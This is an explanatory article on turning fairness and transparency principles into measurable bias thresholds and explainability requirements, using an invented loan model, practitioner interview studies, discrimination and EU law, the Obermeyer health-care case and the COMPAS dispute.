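# Turning responsible-AI principles into bias thresholds and explainability requirements

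## Why principles such as "be fair" give data scientists little to work with

Responsible-AI principles are short public statements of what artificial intelligence should be like. Companies, governments and professional bodies have published many of them since the late 2010s, and most ask for AI that is fair and transparent. Microsoft, for example, states that AI systems "should treat all people fairly". *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that at least 84 initiatives had produced such statements.

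People who build models need requirements they can test. For fairness, this is usually a bias threshold, the largest disparity between groups that an organisation will accept before someone has to act. For transparency, it is an explainability requirement, which specifies what an explanation of a decision must contain, who must receive it and how closely it must match what the model computes. Turning a principle into either of these requires a series of decisions, almost none of which the principle settles.

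Suppose a lender tells its data scientists that their model for estimating how likely each applicant is to repay a loan must be fair and transparent. The team still has to decide which protected groups to compare, meaning groups of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, that discrimination law or policy covers. It also has to decide whether to look at older women separately from older people and women. It could compare how often each group gets a loan, or how often the people in each group who would repay get one. A gap of one percentage point between groups is probably noise and a gap of thirty is probably a serious problem, but the team needs to know the largest gap it can accept. "Transparent" is also hard to apply because people need different information about the model. A refused applicant wants to know what to change before applying again, a regulator wants to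 know whether the lender broke the law, and an engineer looking for a fault needs to see far more of the model than either.

Attempts to turn the principle into a requirement sometimes just repeat it. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) quote an example from the software-engineering literature, which says that a loan system "must ensure that applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". They object that it leaves developers unsure how to measure or enforce fairness. Taken literally, the requirement would also stop the model from doing its job, because lenders judge applicants on their financial background, and Boufaied and colleagues themselves class income and credit score as legitimate inputs. A reading loose enough to allow those inputs would not rule anything out.

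### From principle to consequence

The table shows the steps needed to make each principle usable for the loan model, from stating the principle to deciding what happens when the model fails. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Fairness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The loan model should be fair. | The loan model should be transparent. |
| Requirement | The lender approves women and men at similar rates. | Every refused applicant receives the main reasons for the refusal. |
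| Metric | Difference between the two approval rates | Share of sampled refusals in which the stated reasons match the inputs that lowered the score most |
| Threshold | At most 5 percentage points | At least 95 percent |
| Consequence | Above 5 points, the lender holds the model back until the team has narrowed the gap. | Below 95 percent, staff write the reasons themselves until the team has fixed the explanations. |

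The principle states a value. The requirement turns it into a condition that this particular system can meet or fail, and the metric is the formula that measures how far the system is from meeting it. The threshold is the point at which the result becomes unacceptable. The other rows have little effect without the last one, because nobody would have to act on a gap of, for example, nine points.

Each step from one row to the next involves a new value judgement and needs its own justification. For example, the team could have asked for equal approval rates among people who would go on to repay, instead of among all applicants, and a model can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Mittelstadt argues more generally that people who agree on a principle can still disagree about the requirements they derive from it.

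Data scientists commonly use the word "threshold" for the cut-off, which is the lowest model score that counts as a yes. If the lender approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 80 percent, the cut-off is 80 percent. The cut-off applies to each applicant, whereas a bias threshold applies to the results for whole groups and can't be checked on a single application. The cut-off does affect whether a model meets its bias threshold. Suppose the lender raises the cut-off to 85 percent to reduce defaults. If many women and few men have scores between 80 and 85, women lose more approvals, and a model that passed its fairness check before the change can fail it afterward without being retrained.

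### Why agreement on principles does not travel down the chain

Mittelstadt attributes part of the problem to how people agree on principles. A statement that has to satisfy many different organisations, across every use of AI, tends to end up with words they can all accept, such as "fairness". Philosophers call fairness an essentially contested concept, meaning that people who have thought about it carefully and in good faith still understand it differently. At the lender, one director may think that a fair model ignores sex altogether, and another that it approves women and men equally often. Both vote for the principle, which leaves the data scientist to discover that they disagree.

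Medicine also relies on a few broad principles but applies them more successfully. Mittelstadt names four things that doctors have and AI developers lack. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put patients' interests first. They have a long professional history, with codes of conduct revised after past failures. They have methods for turning principles into daily practice, such as ethics committees and precedents. Finally, licensing boards and courts can punish those who break the rules. Developers in private companies answer first to shareholders, come from many disciplines and do not need a licence. Mittelstadt grants that hospitals face commercial pressure too, but replies that strict regulation protects their patients.

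If this diagnosis is right, a better-worded principle would not help much. The lender's team would still need someone with the authority to define "fair" for this loan model, and some penalty for ignoring that definition. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, supplies some of the enforcement that Mittelstadt found missing in 2019. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it does not specify how large a disparity is acceptable.

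Toolkits and checklists are supposed to help teams turn principles into requirements, but their designers write them for everybody. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied how 13 practitioners from seven organisations adapted a general fairness checklist to their own products. It notes that designers tend to tell users to customise such resources without specifying how, or whose job it is. Copying from a neighbouring project is also risky. The paper describes a team that edited a documentation template for one dataset, then reused that version for another that looked similar. The edited version lacked sections that turned out to matter a great deal for the second dataset. Adapting the checklist helped teams develop a shared language about fairness, but it took effort that colleagues and employers rarely counted as work.

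A serious argument for leaving principles vague is that any principle precise enough to name its metric would be wrong in some contexts. Equal selection rates for women and men may be a sensible aim for a loan model but would be absurd for a model that selects patients for breast-cancer follow-up. Even Mittelstadt concedes that ambiguity can, at best, let people specify requirements to suit the context. The commentary *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* accepts that principles are hard to turn into explicit rules, and considers what other uses they might have. Checklists have a similar limit, because teams have to make some judgements on the spot. A checklist suits a surgical team because its designers can foresee most of the steps, but Madaio and colleagues doubt that any checklist can list in advance what a team must do about an AI system that people will use in unforeseen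 ways.

That is a good defence of vagueness in the top row of the table, but a much weaker defence of an organisation that publishes the top row and leaves the rest blank. Both camps accept that somebody close to the product has to fill in the details. They disagree about whether a principle is useful before then, and about how far anyone can trust a company to fill in the details unsupervised.

### What teams do when nobody decides for them

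Much of the evidence comes from interviews. An early study, *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), drew on interviews with 35 practitioners from 25 teams at 10 companies and a survey of 267 more. According to Boufaied and colleagues' summary, it found that academic research concentrated on algorithms that remove bias, while practitioners cared more about collecting better data. Later interview studies have looked more closely at how teams choose a threshold.

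Reusing a team's existing performance metric is the easiest way to measure fairness, but that metric may miss the relevant harms. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed product managers, then took seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops on measuring a product's performance separately for each demographic group. Some teams split their usual metric by group. This is reasonable in speech recognition, where the standard metric, word error rate, will be higher for speakers of a dialect that the system transcribes less accurately. A text-prediction team usually counted how often people accepted a suggestion, but one of its managers thought this missed the aspects of performance where harm was likely to show up, so the team invented a metric for output quality.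 Most teams had no standard metric, and four had trouble agreeing whether to use a new metric or keep the old one. The workshops were two to six weeks apart, and no team discussed the design in between, although the researchers had encouraged them to continue working on it.

A fraud-detection team in the same study let its customer, the company running the money-transfer platform, choose how strict the model should be. The people whose payments the system might wrongly flag took no part. One team member recalled that the argument "came close to becoming a literal fight" between the fraud side and the business side, and that the team "gave in to the commercial point of view". This is roughly what we would expect from Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine, since nobody involved in the decision owed a duty to the person whose payment was frozen.

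Other teams improvise their own metrics. *Fairness Practices in Industry* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2022 with 11 engineers and researchers at seven large technology companies. All of them built recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a user sees. They typically began with biases they already suspected, tested for them with metrics from their own earlier work, and ended up creating more than five new metrics for each project. One participant described most of these as "intuition-based". About half had difficulty reusing colleagues' metrics, in large part because nobody had documented what the metrics were for. Nine of the 11 estimated that they spent roughly 5 percent of their working time on bias, which seems too little to keep developing that many metrics for each project.

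Even experts have this problem. For *Pragmatic Fairness*, Smith, Madaio and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 specialists in machine-learning fairness, 11 from industry and 10 from universities. The specialists described having to balance the interests of different teams, lacking the power or the data to run the evaluation they wanted, and needing to win over their managers. As a result, they settled for a result that was good enough. Smith's dissertation, *Measuring the Immeasurable* (2025), reports the same interviews at length. In it, three of the industry specialists described working without a bias threshold. They fix how much business performance the company is willing to lose, then make the model as fair as they can within that limit. One gave the example of allowing a drop of a fraction of a percent in how much people engage with their feed.

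These teams therefore have a limit on the cost of fairness but none on unfairness. They can report progress every quarter without ever deciding what gap would be unacceptable. Smith defends the approach as incremental improvement in companies that might otherwise do nothing, and for a music feed that may be the best anyone will get. It seems harder to defend for a loan model, because an applicant or a court may ask why the remaining gap was acceptable, and "it was as far as our profit target allowed" is a weak answer. Some of the specialists distrusted numerical targets for a different reason. One worried that a team could focus on meeting a target while a more serious harm went unexamined, which is a reasonable concern when setting any threshold.

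In the newest of these studies, Boufaied and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners with experience across 23 countries and found no sign that practice has settled. Some practitioners at first confused fairness with accuracy, documentation was patchy, and fairness often gave way to model performance, deadlines and missing features.

All of these samples are small, and they probably make the industry look more concerned about fairness than it is. Several teams recruited through personal contacts and message boards on fairness, then asked participants to pass the invitation on, so people who already cared about the subject were more likely to hear of it. Many participants also worked on recommender or language products, whereas lenders, whom other researchers have interviewed separately, have had to deal with discrimination law for decades.

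The engineers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed found legal guidance much easier to follow than fairness guidance. "If they said no, then it is a clear No", one said of the company's lawyers, adding that the team knew the reasons. Companies had also built tools that engineers could use fairly easily for biases that broke an established rule, such as discrimination against candidates of a certain race. Engineers had more difficulty with goals such as protecting content creators, for which nobody had supplied a method or a standard. They seem able to work within limits when someone states them clearly and can enforce them. But much of the legal advice they praised concerned privacy, where the question is often whether a team may use certain data at all. Fairness questions rarely have a yes-or-no answer, and Yan and colleagues doubt that companies can write fairness rules as rigid as their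 privacy rules.

### Intentional discrimination and disparate impact

For a lender in the United States, the nearest thing to such a rule is discrimination law, which separates intentional discrimination from disparate impact. Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, means treating people worse because of their race, sex or another protected characteristic, as a lender would by subtracting points from women's scores. Disparate impact requires no intent. A neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group and the organisation cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised this doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into the employment statute in 1991. In a hiring case, the people suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity, which they can measure with tests such as the four-fifths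 rule. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and that the business needs it. Even then, the employer can lose if it has refused a less discriminatory alternative, meaning one that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. A model that never receives an applicant's sex can therefore still cause legal trouble, because other inputs may stand in for it. But a team that sets a separate cut-off for each group to close a gap may be committing disparate treatment. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and workers and job applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

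## Choosing what to measure: the decision, the groups and the metric

A fairness metric is a formula that compares a model's decisions or errors across groups or individuals. Before choosing one, a team has to settle which decision to examine, whose results to count, how to sort people into groups and which record to treat as the truth. Any of these choices can change the metric's value even if the model stays the same.

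From here on, the loan example uses the same invented numbers. The lender's model assesses 1,000 applicants each from groups A and B. It approves 600 from group A and 350 from group B.

### The decision and the people it affects

For each person, a lender decides whether to show an advertisement, whether to approve an application, how much to lend and what interest to charge. If a model approves two groups equally often but the lender charges one of them more, comparing approval rates would miss that harm.

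The team also has to know which result people want. Loan approval is usually good for the applicant, although a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off than someone the lender turned down. In criminal justice, a positive prediction is usually bad for the defendant. COMPAS, a score that American courts have used, estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) tests a method on COMPAS records and treats a low-risk rating as the favourable outcome. The selection rate, which is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, makes sense only after the team has decided which outcome is favourable.

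The selection rate also depends on who counts as an applicant. Suppose the lender's website runs an eligibility check that turns away another 200 people from group B before they can apply. If the team counts them, group B's selection rate falls from 35 percent to 29 percent. If the team instead drops 100 incomplete applications from group B, all of which were refused, the rate rises to 39 percent.

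Some models leave out people who are eligible for a service. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, describes a cervical screening model whose designers had not prepared the patient data to identify eligible transgender patients. Those patients had to ask their doctors for screening themselves. A metric that covered only the patients the model identified as eligible would not have revealed the problem.

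### Groups, intersections and the reference group

Discrimination law supplies a first list of groups, but the list varies by country and product. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) lists the characteristics protected by two American lending laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act. Both laws cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act adds age, marital status and receipt of public assistance, while the Fair Housing Act adds disability and family status. A mortgage lender has to consider both laws, but a car-loan company mainly has to consider the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Britain's Equality Act also covers pregnancy, gender reassignment and sexual orientation.

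Checking one characteristic at a time can hide a large disparity. For example, a model might assess 400 loan applicants, with 100 each of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. If it approves 70 of the younger women, 30 of the older women, 30 of the younger men and 70 of the older men, the selection rate is 50 percent for women, men, younger people and older people. The model passes the checks for sex and age, yet older women are approved less than half as often as older men. Checking combinations of characteristics would reveal this, but each extra split leaves fewer people in each group and makes the results noisier.

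With more than two groups, the team needs a reference group for the impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the reference group's rate. The reference can be the group with the highest rate or one the team chooses. Suppose a third group has only 20 applicants and the model approves 18 of them, or 90 percent. Relative to this group, group B's impact ratio is 0.39 and group A's is 0.67. Relative to group A, group B's is 0.58. A large, fixed reference group gives steadier results, but it can hide that the reference group itself has a lower selection rate than another group. Barach avoids that problem by using the group with the higher favourable rate as the reference for each characteristic, but this makes the choice of reference depend on the data.

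### How the lender knows who belongs to which group

Asking people is the simplest way to find out which group they belong to, but lenders in the United States often can't require an answer. Chen and colleagues explain that credit-card and car-loan companies must show that they do not discriminate by race but may not require applicants to state their race. They may invite applicants to volunteer it, on the understanding that it will be used only to check compliance. Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race and ethnicity, but applicants do not have to answer. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a new method for inferring race, notes that a substantial share of mortgage records lack this information.

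Regulators and lenders fill the gap by guessing. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG, which combines census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the method scales the results so that the probabilities for all races add up to one. Multiplying the terms assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. The output is a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that an applicant is White. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case that ended in a $98 million fine for a major car-loan company. The case was controversial, in part because other researchers had found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities.

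Chen and colleagues show how that can happen with a small example. A town has two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one. The true selection rates are 70 percent for the advantaged group and 30 percent for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only the addresses assigns each person to their neighbourhood's majority group. The estimated rates are then 100 percent and 0 percent, a gap of 100 points.

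The analyst could instead count each resident of the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a person in the advantaged group and 0.3 of a person in the other. In this example, that gives the correct gap of 40 points, because neighbours receive the same decision whatever their race. Fractional counting fails when the lender treats neighbours differently by race. In a second example, the lender approves the disadvantaged group slightly more often within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. Assigning everyone to the likelier group gives 46 points, and fractional counting gives about 18. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning people to the likelier group generally overstated the gap, while fractional counting tended to understate it.

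More data does not solve the problem. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) proves that an analyst who has only proxies for group membership generally cannot determine the true disparity. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) adds that, under realistic assumptions, neither of the two common methods converges on the true disparity as the number of applications grows. *STRATA* warns that BISG tends to classify people from minorities as White, so a lender that relies on it may underestimate its own disparities.

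*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction for disparity estimates that rely on inferred race. The correction assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share other recorded characteristics. This seems plausible for a model that never receives names, but less plausible where a loan officer reads the application and may react to the name. Either way, a lender that has inferred race should not treat an impact ratio of 0.58 as if it were based on the race applicants reported themselves.

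### What European law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a lender can compare women and men much more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. Guessing ethnicity from a surname probably does not avoid the restriction, because the EU's Court of Justice has applied it to data that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly.

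The AI Act originally contained an exception in Article 10(5), which let providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. Older guidance still cites that paragraph, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted it and put a broader permission in a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

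- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people can see the data.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
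- It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The old exception covered only providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or have it developed. Article 4a also covers deployers, which use these systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The regulation describes bias detection as a "substantial public interest", which links the permission to an existing exception in the GDPR. In a joint opinion of January 2026, two EU data protection bodies had recommended limiting data processing for bias detection to what is strictly necessary and clearly defining its scope, according to the National Law Review.

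Article 4a does not require the organisations it newly covers to test for bias. The rest of Article 10 does require this of providers of high-risk systems, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for many of them, including providers of credit-scoring systems. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A European lender can therefore collect ethnicity data to test its model now, under strict conditions, but may not have to. Those conditions could also make testing awkward, because the ban on access by other parties, read literally, would make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, and the deletion rule may leave the lender without data for a later check.

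### Whether the recorded outcome measures the right thing

Many fairness metrics compare the model's decisions with actual outcomes, or with the organisation's record of them. If that record is a poor measure of what the organisation cares about, a model can pass the test and still do serious harm.

The best-known example comes from American health care, where health systems use commercial software to select patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product using a large academic hospital's records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile of risk, above which the hospital automatically identified patients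 for its programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Measurements of blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function also showed that Black patients were sicker.

The software did not use race as an input. The manufacturer had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, because insurance claims record costs well and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, on average, than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software's predictions understated how sick they were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and different treatment by doctors.

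A fairness test based on cost would have found little wrong. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so the score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The researchers found the disparity only when they compared the score with patients' health. They simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

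The researchers also trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent when it predicted chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for the total-cost model.

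The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the inputs and the training method but replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, which reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, but their judgement had done much less to correct the problem. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

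Repayment seems a more direct measure for a lender than cost was for a hospital, but it has similar weaknesses. If staff give group A more time to catch up after a missed payment, the lender will record fewer defaults in that group. Discrimination elsewhere can also affect repayment. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of a person with a disability who struggles to repay because employers are less willing to hire them. The recorded default is accurate, but a metric that uses it as ground truth doesn't account for why the person defaulted.

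Lenders also never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid. They can estimate this from how those people repaid other lenders, or by approving a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse. The running example assumes we know whether each applicant would repay.

### One loan model, four results

In group A, 600 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, and in group B, 400 would. These shares are the groups' base rates. The table below combines the two groups' confusion matrices, which sort decisions by whether they were right.

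| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Group A, refused | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| **Group A, all** | **600** | **400** | **1,000** |
| Group B, approved | 280 | 70 | 350 |
| Group B, refused | 120 | 530 | 650 |
| **Group B, all** | **400** | **600** | **1,000** |

An approved applicant who repays is a true positive (TP), and one who defaults is a false positive (FP). A refused applicant who would have repaid is a false negative (FN), and one who would have defaulted is a true negative (TN). The most common fairness metrics combine these four counts in different ways.

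| Metric | What must be equal | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | (TP + FP) / all applicants | 60% | 35% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 70% |
| Equalized odds | True positive rate and false positive rate | The formula above, and FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 30% | 70% and 11.7% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who repay | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

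The selection rates differ by 25 percentage points, and the impact ratio is 35 / 60, or 0.58. The true positive rates differ by 10 points, so applicants who would repay are more likely to get a loan if they belong to group A. The false positive rates differ by about 18 points. Predictive parity holds exactly, because four in five approved applicants repay in each group. If the lender accepts gaps of up to five points, the model passes the predictive parity test but fails the other three.

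The results differ largely because the base rates differ. The model refuses 120 people who would have repaid in each group, but they are a fifth of the qualified applicants in group A and three-tenths of those in group B. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. It is higher for group B (81 percent) than for group A (76 percent), mainly because the model correctly refuses more people in group B.

Each metric reflects a different person's point of view. Equal opportunity matters most to an applicant who would repay and wants the same chance of approval as anyone else who would. Predictive parity matters to the lender, which wants an approval to carry the same risk in both groups. Demographic parity does not use repayment, which is an advantage if nobody trusts the repayment records and a disadvantage if they are sound. False positives are harder to interpret. Group A's higher rate means a larger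 share of its unqualified applicants get loans, which could help them or lead them into debt. In a criminal-justice score, a false positive is someone wrongly labelled dangerous, so a higher rate is plainly worse.

### Calibration, individual fairness and counterfactual fairness

Calibration across groups applies to every score, whereas predictive parity covers only people above the cut-off. Among applicants to whom the model gives a 70 percent chance of repaying, about 70 in 100 should repay in both group A and group B. A lender that uses scores to set interest rates needs calibration because, if the same score corresponded to different repayment rates in the two groups, the lender would overcharge one of them.

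Calibration relies on the recorded outcome being the right one, and the health-care software shows how much this matters. Crude scores can also be calibrated. A lender could ignore income and payment history and give every applicant the average repayment rate of their neighbourhood. If both groups repay equally often within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, but the lender would still refuse reliable applicants in poor neighbourhoods because of their neighbours' repayment records.

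Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires that similar applicants have similar chances of approval. If d(i, j) is the distance between applicants i and j, then P(approve i) should be close to P(approve j) whenever d(i, j) is close to zero. Choosing d is difficult because it requires deciding in advance what makes applicants similar, which is what d is meant to measure. For example, two applicants may earn the same salary, but one took three years off work to raise children, and someone has to decide whether that difference counts. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018), the researchers who proposed individual fairness suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation could define the distance. Either would have more authority than a data scientist to make the choice, but would find it just as hard.

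A decision is counterfactually fair if the same person would have received it had they belonged to another group. Testing this takes more than changing "female" to "male" on the form, because a person's sex may also have affected their occupation, hours and income. To work out how those other inputs would have changed, the team needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. Kusner and Loftus point out that several causal models can fit the same data equally well, so the team cannot tell from the data alone which is right. Two teams could disagree about whether the same loan model is fair because they made different assumptions about why women in the data earn less.

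Barach proposes a simpler test. An auditor lists the protected characteristics and their close proxies, resets them to the values of the advantaged group, and runs the applicant through the model again. If the decision changes, the auditor flags it. This requires only access to the model, not a causal theory. In Barach's test on census income data, reviewing 5 percent of decisions found 55 percent of the people the model had harmed, compared with 6 percent when reviewers chose cases by group. But Barach counts people as harmed if resetting those same inputs would have turned a refusal into an acceptance, so the result mainly shows that the method finds the cases it was designed to find. An auditor who leaves a proxy off the list will miss its effects.

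### Ratios and differences

A team can compare two groups' rates by subtracting one from the other or dividing one by the other, and the choice can reverse the result. Suppose one model approves 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of another, while a second model approves 90 percent and 80 percent. The difference is one point for the first model and ten points for the second, while the ratios are 0.50 and 0.89. With a five-point limit on the difference, the first model passes and the second fails, but a minimum ratio of 0.80 reverses both results.

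Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, a paper for FAccT, the main academic conference on fairness in AI. They contacted five teams whose recent FAccT papers had used either differences or ratios in training models. All five had used differences and said they had done so simply because earlier papers had. Five teams is a small sample, but they were specialists in the field.

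Yeh and colleagues generally prefer ratios. For any two rates, the methods have a simple relationship:

1 − (smaller rate / larger rate) = difference / larger rate

In the loan example, one minus the ratio (1 − 0.58) equals the difference divided by the larger rate (0.25 / 0.60), or about 0.42. Since the larger rate can't exceed 100 percent, a minimum ratio also limits the difference. If the smaller rate is at least 90 percent of the larger one, the two can't be more than ten percentage points apart. But a small difference doesn't guarantee a ratio close to one. Suppose a crime-prediction model wrongly labels 2 percent of Black people and 1 percent of White people as high-risk. The difference looks negligible, but a Black person is twice as likely to be wrongly labeled.

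They also generated 1.5 million simple models with random settings and tested them on criminal-justice records and on a set of political statements labelled true or false. When they left group membership and its proxies out of the inputs, the differences in error rates stayed small, but the ratios still ranged from one extreme to the other. A team could therefore meet a limit on the difference without doing anything to make its model fairer. The researchers recommend ratios especially when rates are close to zero, and advise teams that use differences to report ratios as well. The choice between the two matters much less when all the rates fall within a narrow range well above zero.

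Ratios have their own weakness because they depend on whether the team counts successes or failures. The loan model approves 80 percent of qualified applicants in group A and 70 percent in group B, a ratio of 0.88. It refuses 20 percent and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.67. With a minimum of 0.80, the same decisions pass if the lender counts approvals and fail if it counts refusals. The difference is ten percentage points either way. A difference is also easier to convert into a number of people. Among 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, a ten-point gap means 100 more refusals in one group than in the other.

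A ratio therefore seems better for rare outcomes, such as a false accusation of fraud, and a difference is often easier to interpret when both rates are well above zero. The lender should specify the exact rate in its requirement, including whether it counts approvals or refusals, before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a team whose model fails one version of the test can switch to the other.

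## Checking which fairness metrics can be met together

The first loan model had predictive parity but failed the tests for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. Sometimes no model can pass all four tests, so it is worth checking whether one can before a team tries to fix the three failures. Much of what researchers know about conflicts between fairness metrics comes from an argument over COMPAS, a score used in criminal justice.

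### The COMPAS dispute

The argument began in 2016 with *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the COMPAS score by the American news organisation ProPublica. Its reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated 5 or more as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

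| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low-risk score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low-risk score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| **Base rate (share with a new arrest)** | **51%** | **39%** |
| **False positive rate** | **45%** | **23%** |
| **False negative rate** | **28%** | **48%** |
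| **Share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest** | **63%** | **59%** |

ProPublica objected mainly to the false positives. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the score had predictive parity, because a higher-risk score was correct at about the same rate for both races. In ProPublica's own counts, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of White defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended.

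Both sides had their figures right, but they divided the same false positives by different totals. The 805 Black defendants wrongly scored as higher risk were 37 percent of all Black defendants scored as higher risk, and 45 percent of all Black defendants with no new arrest. For the 349 White defendants, the shares were 41 percent and 23 percent. The first percentage in each pair is the one a judge reading a score wants, because it measures how often scores like it are wrong. In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica argued that the score looks very different to defendants, particularly those it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

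Raising the cut-off above 5, which some critics thought was too low, does not remove the disparity. When the reporters counted only scores of 8 or more as high-risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to have a false high-risk score.

### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that COMPAS could not have had both predictive parity and equal error rates, because the base rates of Black and White defendants differed. The proof needs only the confusion matrix. In a group of N people with base rate p, the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) give the number of true and false positives:

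TP = TPR × p × N

FP = FPR × (1 − p) × N

Dividing the second line by the first removes N:

FP / TP = (FPR / TPR) × (1 − p) / p

Predictive parity compares each group's positive predictive value (PPV), which equals TP / (TP + FP). This gives another expression for the same ratio:

FP / TP = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

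FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

In the first loan model, group A has a base rate of 60 percent, a PPV of 80 percent and a true positive rate of 80 percent. The identity gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.25 × 0.80, or 30 percent, which matches the confusion matrix. For group B it gives 0.67 × 0.25 × 0.70, or about 11.7 percent.

Predictive parity makes the middle factor the same in both groups, and equal opportunity makes the last factor the same. The first factor is the odds that someone in the group has the outcome, and it depends only on the base rate. If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. In the loan example the odds are 1.5 and 0.67, so group A's false positive rate would have to be 2.25 times group B's. A useful model that meets both metrics can have equal false positive rates only if it makes no false positives. A lender that approved nobody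 who would default would meet this condition, even if it refused many people who would have repaid, but real credit models are not that accurate.

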